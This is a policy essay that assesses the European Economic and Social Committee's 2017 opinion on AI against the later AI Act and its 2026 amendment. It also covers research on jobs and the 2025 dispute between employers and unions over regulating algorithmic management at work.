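The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Providers must make sure that high-risk systems keep logs, because it is hard to reconstruct what happened without them. The National Law Review reports that the duties for credit assessment and law enforcement systems will apply only from 2 December 2027.

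### Privacy and influence on children

The EESC was worried that household appliances, toys, cars, health trackers and smartphones send personal data to their manufacturers, who may sell it on (3.13). It thought the GDPR, which began to apply a year later, would do much to protect people. Its modest demand was that the EU monitor whether informed consent, free choice and the rights to see and correct one's data worked in practice (3.15).

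Muller said in the interview that consent can be weak because people who refuse to share data with a fitness app often can't use it at all. She would like a pedometer whose owner can decide whether to share the data, without consequences either way. Insurance makes the problem worse, because an insurer could draw conclusions about someone who never visits the gym but goes to the liquor store every week. Neither fact is medical, and the customer may never find out that the insurer used them.

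The Committee was also concerned about AI designed to influence children's behaviour and wishes (3.14). The AI Act bans systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities, but only if this distorts people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A talking toy that makes a child want more toys would probably remain legal under this rule. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, goes further on one point by banning advertising to minors based on profiles of them.

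Since 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendment has banned companies from offering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The EESC had worried about what AI could do with personal data, not about fake images.

### Participation and the steering of voters

The Committee sees AI as both an opportunity and a threat for democracy. In paragraph 3.36, it calls on the EU and national governments to use AI to involve people in policy and make official decisions more transparent. It gives no examples, but a ministry could use AI to sort and summarise thousands of replies to a public consultation. This would do more harm than good if the summary left out unusual views.

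The opinion gives more space to the threats. The EESC fears that algorithms that select news on social media narrow what people read and divide society further, and it mentions "filter bubbles" and fake news during the 2016 US election (3.37). It also mentions reports that AI had been used to predict people's preferences and steer their votes (3.38). The opinion names no company, but similar allegations about the consultancy Cambridge Analytica were in the press at the time and became a scandal in 2018.

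The Committee was right to word these claims cautiously. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in their political polarisation. This is evidence against the idea that the ranking algorithm quickly polarises users, though it does not rule out slower effects or effects on society as a whole.

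The EESC proposed standards to make algorithms transparent and open to inspection. The EU has since adopted several rules of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks they pose to elections and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. A 2024 regulation restricts the targeting of political advertising online. The AI Act treats systems intended to influence votes as high-risk and requires labels on deepfakes. The Commission has drafted guidelines on these transparency duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

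### Standards, a European label and shared infrastructure

To enforce its demands, the EESC proposes standards for the verification and validation of AI systems (1.8 and 3.16). In engineering, verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. For example, a bank would verify that its credit model calculates risks as designed, and validate it by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did.

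In the press release, Muller compared such standards to those for food and household appliances. The comparison works for security and reliability, which engineers can measure. It works less well for the "ethical values" that the Committee also wants the standards to cover, because people disagree about questions such as what makes a credit model fair.

The AI Act relies heavily on standards. A provider that follows the official European standards can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. But the standards were late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the duties for high-risk systems.

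The EESC also wanted European certification and labels to give what its position paper called "responsible European AI systems" an advantage on the world market. It assumed, without giving evidence, that customers would choose AI because of such a label. The EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019) asked again for certification, this time based on test procedures. High-risk systems will carry the CE mark, but the mark is only a declaration that a product meets the legal minimum. In 2020 the Commission considered a voluntary label for other AI systems, but the AI Act doesn't include one.

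The Committee had more success with infrastructure. It wanted the EU to provide good data, places to test AI under realistic conditions, and open-source environments for training it that protect people's privacy, because a small number of private companies controlled most of these resources (4.4). In its 2018 strategy, the European Commission promised three similar things:

- an "AI-on-demand platform", a single access point for data, computing power, tools and algorithms;
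- test facilities for health care, transport, infrastructure maintenance, food and farming, and manufacturing;
- a support centre to help companies and public authorities share data.

The Commission's purpose differed somewhat from the Committee's. It mainly wanted to help small businesses adopt AI, and it did not require open source. The AI Act later addressed the Committee's complaint about obstacles to testing AI in public by setting rules for trials under real-world conditions.

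### Research money and a review of the law

In part 4 of the opinion, the EESC argues that policymakers can't leave socially responsible AI to companies, even though some had started initiatives such as OpenAI. It wants Horizon 2020, then the EU's research programme, to fund more work on the social effects of AI. It complains that the programme's "Societal Challenges" pillar lagged behind the other two, "Excellent Science" and "Industrial Leadership". The Polish edition says specifically that the pillar had less funding than the others. This is wrong for the original budget, in which Societal Challenges was the largest pillar, with nearly €30 billion out of about €77 billion.

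The Committee's best idea here, in 4.3, is that whenever the EU funds a disruptive AI innovation, it should also fund research into that innovation's effects on society. The Commission raised its spending on AI research by around 70%, to about €1.5 billion for 2018–2020. Its priorities included industrial research, research centres, uptake by businesses and applications in areas such as health, but there was no matching money for studying the effects on society.

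The EESC also wanted a quick review of existing law. The 2016 overview by the Parliament's STOA panel had listed 39 EU regulations, directives, declarations and communications that might need changes, along with the Charter of Fundamental Rights. They covered transport, systems with both civilian and military uses, civil liberties, safety, health and energy. The EU changed some laws separately, including the one on product liability, but never revised the listed texts as a package. The last articles of the AI Act amend several other laws, mostly on transport.

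In point 3.35, the Committee writes that regional rules would be insufficient and would even have undesirable effects, so the EU should lead the way to worldwide ones. The EU later passed a regional law, the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with that position. The European Commission claims on its *AI Act* page that the Act "positions Europe to play a leading role globally", but this would satisfy the Committee only if other countries followed.

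### How much influence the opinion had

Muller and the EESC have claimed a great deal of influence on the Commission. When the Commission announced an expert group on AI in March 2018, the EESC welcomed the move and said the Commission had "fully" taken its requests on board, according to EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy*. At the time, the group had no members and the strategy had not come out yet. In June, Muller told Agence Europe that the Commission had taken her suggestions "almost 100% into account". The agency itself wrote that her text had served as a basis for the strategy.

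The Commission's own documents support only a modest claim about the opinion's influence. The introduction to the strategy mentions the opinion in half a sentence, after the Parliament's resolution on robotics, and gives the reference in a footnote. It also mentions a more direct cause, an October 2017 invitation from the heads of state and government to propose a European approach to AI. When the European Commission (2018) announced the expert group, it listed the EESC only among the bodies it would work with, and said it had already issued a call for an AI-on-demand platform.

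According to the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, the group also had to base the ethics guidelines on earlier work by the EU Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission.

The guidelines have a lot in common with the opinion, including safety, privacy, transparency and fairness. But many people were asking for these things in 2017 and 2018, so the overlap is weak evidence that the opinion influenced the guidelines. The phrase "human-in-command" is better evidence, since it is distinctive and appeared in the guidelines after Muller joined the group. But she was one of 52 members by her own count, although the Commission had planned for no more than 30.

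The link between the guidelines and the AI Act is clearer. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018 and delivered a revised version in March 2019 (European Commission, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168*, 2019). The Commission used parts of the guidelines for the high-risk requirements in its 2021 proposal. The EESC welcomed this and asked for the remaining parts to be included too. The opinion therefore probably had some influence on the Act through Muller's work in the group, but nobody has documented how much.

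### The objection that rules slow Europe down

The Verbond van Verzekeraars put a common objection to Muller. Dutch doctors had complained that strict European privacy rules were holding back medical research and forcing them to make do with American data. Muller answered that the rules allow more than doctors think, and that many give up too soon because they don't know what is legal. She said she would rather move a little more slowly and fix things than move fast and break them. She also denied that Europe was behind, saying it was setting the world standard for responsible AI and that American and Chinese companies would have to comply if they wanted to sell there.

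She partly concedes the objection in her first point, because if doctors can't tell what the rules allow, the rules are slowing them down. Her point about market access is true of companies that want European customers, but it doesn't show that Europeans will develop AI themselves. A foreign company can also delay a product or keep it out of Europe.

Europe was behind in private AI investment before it had any AI law. According to the Commission's 2018 strategy, private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act applied in 2016, so they can't have caused that gap, although they may have widened it since.

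The EU has partly accepted the objection. The 2026 amendment postponed key duties and eased the requirements for some businesses, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) still considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU has only gained time. The delay is also a problem for Muller's argument, because the EU can hardly set the world standard for high-risk AI with rules it has not yet applied.

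## Work, education and inequality

According to the EESC, people agree that AI will affect the amount and kind of work available and the social systems that depend on it, but they disagree about how fast and how far (3.18). The EESC adopts the term "second machine age", which Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT use for the present period, and sees two differences from the first (3.19). The new machines replace thinking, whereas older ones mostly replaced muscle power, so they affect educated people too. AI is also a general-purpose technology that affects nearly all sectors at once.

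Only the point about thinking is new. Steam and electricity were also general-purpose technologies, though they took decades to spread and software can spread much faster.

The Committee welcomes AI for dangerous, heavy, dirty or boring work, but expects it to also do more data analysis, planning and prediction, which highly educated people often do (3.20). It does not expect whole jobs to disappear on a large scale, because most jobs consist of several activities and AI is unlikely to take over all of them. But it expects almost everyone to have part of their job automated (3.21).

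New jobs will also appear, but nobody can predict which, how many or how soon (3.22). The Committee notes that Google and Facebook create enormous value with relatively few employees, and it fears that a growing group of flexible workers will have only badly paid mini-tasks. AI can also make existing jobs worse (3.23). Employers can use it to monitor their staff, algorithms already assign work without human involvement, and people may lose important skills if they rely on AI.

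In paragraph 1.10, the Committee recommends that the EU, governments, employers and unions work out together which sectors AI will affect, how much and when. It also wants investment in sectors where AI has little or no influence, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that AI affects nearly all sectors.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

The opinion itself contains no forecast of job losses. The EESC's press release gives figures, often extreme, that range from 5% to 100% over 20 years. It also cites a McKinsey report in support of Muller's view that AI will probably replace parts of jobs rather than entire jobs.

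Much of the disagreement about how many jobs will disappear comes from what researchers count. Kremer and Went (2018) compare the best-known estimates in *Mastering the digital transformation*. Frey and Osborne predicted in 2013 that computers could take over 47% of American jobs within 20 years. Researchers who looked at the separate tasks within jobs estimated that far fewer might disappear completely, about 9% in a study for the OECD and less than 5% in McKinsey's. For example, computers might take over an accountant's bookkeeping without eliminating the job if the accountant also spends half the week advising clients.

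None of these figures is a forecast of unemployment. *L'intelligenza artificiale* (2018), the EESC's opinion on AI and jobs, points out that politics, regulation, the economy, demography and public acceptance also determine whether anyone uses a technology. The estimates are too old to show what AI can do in late 2026.

### Complementarity and co-creation

The EESC insists that governments, employers and unions can influence technology, and that they should consider what people do well and what we want them to go on doing (3.24). The Committee prefers complementarity, or "augmented intelligence", in which people and machines work together and strengthen each other. This requires workers to help develop the AI systems they will use ("co-creation"), so that the systems are useful and workers keep enough autonomy, control and enjoyment in their work (3.25).

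Both ideas were central to *Mastering the Robot*, a 2015 WRR study that Went edited with Monique Kremer and André Knottnerus. The WRR set out four themes: co-creation, complementary skills, "ownership of work" (being master of one's own job) and the distribution of the gains. The EESC's 2017 opinion takes up all four in almost the same order. It does not cite the study, but the themes very probably came from it, since Went helped draft the opinion. The 2018 opinion does cite the WRR.

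Kremer and Went also argue that employers have a reason to want complementarity, because autonomy is good for productivity. They quote the economist Anna Salomons, who concluded that treating employees like robots would hinder the gains from real robots. But some employers will find it cheaper, at least in the short run, to monitor people closely or employ fewer of them, so they may need encouragement to choose complementary systems.

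### Who decides what happens to the time saved

Suppose an insurer has ten claims handlers who each work 40 hours a week. An AI tool takes over half of each handler's tasks, such as entering data and drafting letters, but each of them spends five hours a week checking its output. The same number of claims now takes the team 250 hours a week instead of 400. As the EESC expected, the tool has not taken over anybody's whole job. The insurer could then:

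- keep everyone on 40 hours and use the extra 150 for difficult claims and conversations with customers;
- keep everyone on the same pay for a 25-hour week;
- take on more business, although it would need 60% more claims to fill the time;
- cut three jobs, since seven people can easily do 250 hours of work.

The same tool can therefore complement workers or replace some of them, depending on how the employer uses the time it saves. The argument about tasks is a good reason to doubt that claims handling will disappear as an occupation, but the three people who are replaced still lose their jobs.

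The Committee partly recognises this when it says people can use the time for other tasks *if* governments, employers and unions make that a priority (3.21). But it doesn't say who should decide. Normally the employer does, within the limits of employment law and any collective agreement.

Co-creation doesn't solve the problem either, because it gives the handlers a say in the tool's design but not in staffing. They might persuade the developers to leave calls with bereaved customers to people, but they have little reason to share what they know if they may lose their jobs to the tool. The insurer would probably have to rule out dismissals, or agree on how to share the saved time, before the design work starts. The 2018 opinion is more practical. It calls on employers to explore alternatives such as training, moving to other work or help with starting a business, even when redundancies seem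 unavoidable.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Early studies of AI's effect on employment have produced different results. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers with official records and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, far less than the claims handlers in the example.

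Brynjolfsson, whom the EESC had cited in 2017, reached a more worrying result with two Stanford colleagues in August 2025. American payroll records showed that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it, which suggests that the EESC was right to care about the difference. Other causes, such as a general slump in hiring at technology companies, are hard to rule out. Both studies mostly cover the period before AI agents could carry out long tasks alone, so neither is a good guide to the effects of current systems.

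A fall in hiring among young people would fit the example, because an insurer that needs fewer handlers can avoid dismissals by not taking on trainees. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) notes that the European Parliament warned in a late-2025 report that AI may lead to the "phasing out of certain entry-level jobs", through which people traditionally enter the labour market. The EESC did not foresee this in 2017. It worried that experienced workers would forget their skills, but trainees who never handle the simple cases may never learn those skills.

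The Committee's concern about management by algorithm has proved justified. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, report that 42% of the EU employers in a survey use AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrust it for that purpose. They also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting the workers improved job quality while keeping the productivity gains. This is encouraging for co-creation, but three firms is a small sample, and firms that agree to such an experiment may already be on good terms with their staff.

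### Skills that AI will not take over

The EESC agreed with the Commission that people need digital skills, but it did not want education policy to concentrate on programming, because not everyone can or wants to become a programmer. It also wanted money to go to skills that AI does not threaten (3.26), such as those needed for tasks that centre on human contact, tasks that people and machines do together, and tasks we want people to keep doing. It recommended that everyone learn to work with AI from an early age, with particular attention to ethics and privacy (3.27).

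The advice about programming was good, given how much software AI now writes. It is much harder to say which skills are safe from AI. The Committee names creativity, empathy and cooperation as human strengths (3.24), but AI systems can now write stories, make pictures and hold sympathetic conversations. A school that had built its curriculum around creativity because it expected AI to lack it would have been mistaken, though there are other good reasons to teach creativity.

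Training people for tasks we want humans to keep is safer because it depends on a choice rather than a forecast of what AI will be able to do. Patients may want a human nurse even if a machine could do the work. The EESC's wording also moved in this direction. The Dutch text of the 2017 opinion recommends that people develop skills that AI will not or *cannot* take over (1.11), while the EESC's position paper (2019) refers to "skills that AI will not or should not acquire". Keeping people in these jobs requires funding for their wages as well as training.

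Education also can't settle the dispute over the claims handlers' time. Even if all ten were excellent at working with AI, the insurer would still need only seven. In 2018 the EESC itself concluded that education and training would not be enough.

### Five companies and the owners of AI

On inequality, the Committee begins by saying that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft control most AI development, including the platforms, data and expertise (3.28). Some of them offer their development platforms as open source, but the Committee says this does not guarantee everyone full access to AI. It was right, since a small company can download free software and still lack the data and computing power to build a competing system. This concern was one reason the Committee wanted a European AI infrastructure.

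The list of companies is out of date. OpenAI appears in the opinion only as an example of an initiative for responsible AI, but it has since become a leading developer. However, it relied on a great deal of money and computing power from Microsoft to do so, which tends to support the Committee's point.

The Committee is also concerned about technological change that mainly benefits the owners of an innovation and weakens the position of labour (3.29). If the insurer cuts three jobs that each cost €50,000 a year and pays €50,000 a year for the tool, the insurer's owners gain €100,000 a year and the software company gets the other €50,000. The seven remaining handlers gain nothing unless their pay rises. The state also loses the income tax and social contributions on three salaries, at least until those people find other work.

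The Committee mentions four ideas that were already under discussion (3.30). They would work quite differently:

- **An AI tax** would take part of the insurer's gain. Lawmakers would have to decide which software counts as AI, and a simple tax on its use would also hit an insurer that kept all ten handlers.
- **An AI dividend** would share the profits more widely. Kremer and Went suggest considering a "robot dividend" for everyone, paid through a social wealth fund.
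- **Shared ownership** by employers and workers would give the handlers part of the return on the tool, but it would do nothing for people whose employer has no profitable AI.
- **An unconditional basic income** would reach everyone, including the three who lost their jobs. It would also be very expensive, and it leaves open who should pay.

In 2017 the EESC called for research into all of these without endorsing any, and wanted to weigh the benefits to people against the risk of holding back useful AI (3.31). In 2018 it asked the EU institutions to start a debate on how to finance public budgets and social protection, because taxes on income from work were still Europe's main source of revenue. It also wanted the debate to cover how to share the benefits of digitalisation, but it again left the choice of method open.

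### Where employers and unions part

For some years, employers and unions in the EESC could agree on AI at work. The 2018 opinion, by the rapporteur Franca Salis-Madinier, passed by 183 votes to 1 with 2 abstentions, even though it went further than Muller's. It said a worker must never merely carry out a machine's orders, and that workers should be able to understand the criteria behind algorithms that hire or assess them. A 2019 opinion, also by Salis-Madinier and adopted by 198 votes to 1, repeated that employers should inform and consult workers before introducing AI that changes how they organise or supervise work.

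The agreement ended in January 2025 with another Salis-Madinier text, the EESC's *Pro-worker AI*. It passed by only 142 votes to 103, with 14 abstentions. The employers' counter-opinion, which lost by 112 votes to 136, still won 43% of the votes, far more than the quarter that the EESC gives as the threshold for appending a counter-opinion. (The Employers' Group's own announcement mentions a third.)

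The main dispute was over new legislation. In 2018 the EESC asked the EU to apply and strengthen existing commitments on consulting workers. In 2025 it wanted a new EU legal instrument that would, among other things, extend rules from the Platform Work Directive to all workers. That directive protects people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers, from some kinds of management by algorithm.

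The employers' best argument is that the EU should enforce its existing laws before adding more. Stefano Mallia, president of the Employers' Group, said in the group's announcement of its counter-opinion that changing the rules before they had taken effect would discourage investment. It would also conflict with the EU's promise to cut reporting requirements by 25%. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) adds that the AI Act already binds employers as well as AI providers, and has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025. The employers do not deny that AI can cause stress, excessive monitoring and a loss of autonomy, but they want employers and unions to deal with these problems within national systems. This is a serious point, because a procedure that suits German works councils may not suit a country without them.

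The unions' best reply is that enforcement cannot fill gaps in the law. The AI Act obliges employers to inform workers about high-risk systems, but industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, complains that the act mentions consultation only in a non-binding recital. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that no EU law covers every form of algorithmic management in ordinary jobs, and that privacy law is not enough. A program that sets each claims handler a quota of 60 files a day could comply with every rule on personal data and still make the job unbearable. In *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, the European Trade Union Confederation therefore calls for a directive covering all workplaces, with a right to challenge and overturn AI decisions that affect workers' jobs or well-being.

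The unions are right about the gap, and the employers' advice to wait has become less convincing because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. A new EU law is one remedy, but the AI Act also allows governments and collective agreements to protect workers better. That could lead to different rules in every country, which Salis-Madinier wanted to avoid.

The 2025 opinion demands that people remain in control whenever they work with machines. According to the EESC, Isabel Yglesias Julià, who presented the employers' case, also invoked the "human-in-command principle". Both sides can appeal to human control because the phrase does not specify which human. In paragraph 3.25 of the 2017 opinion, it is clearly the worker, who should keep enough autonomy and control, but the phrase also fits a manager who decides alone what to do with the team's 150 hours.

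The dispute has since moved to the other EU institutions. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work* reports that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, told the EESC the day after the vote that she would push for new legislation. In December 2025, employers' organisations used DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work* (2025) to urge the Parliament to reject the proposed legislation attached to its report on AI at work, but the Parliament still adopted a report calling for a dedicated proposal. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Mînzatu hoped that the Commission would adopt its Quality Jobs Act, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026.
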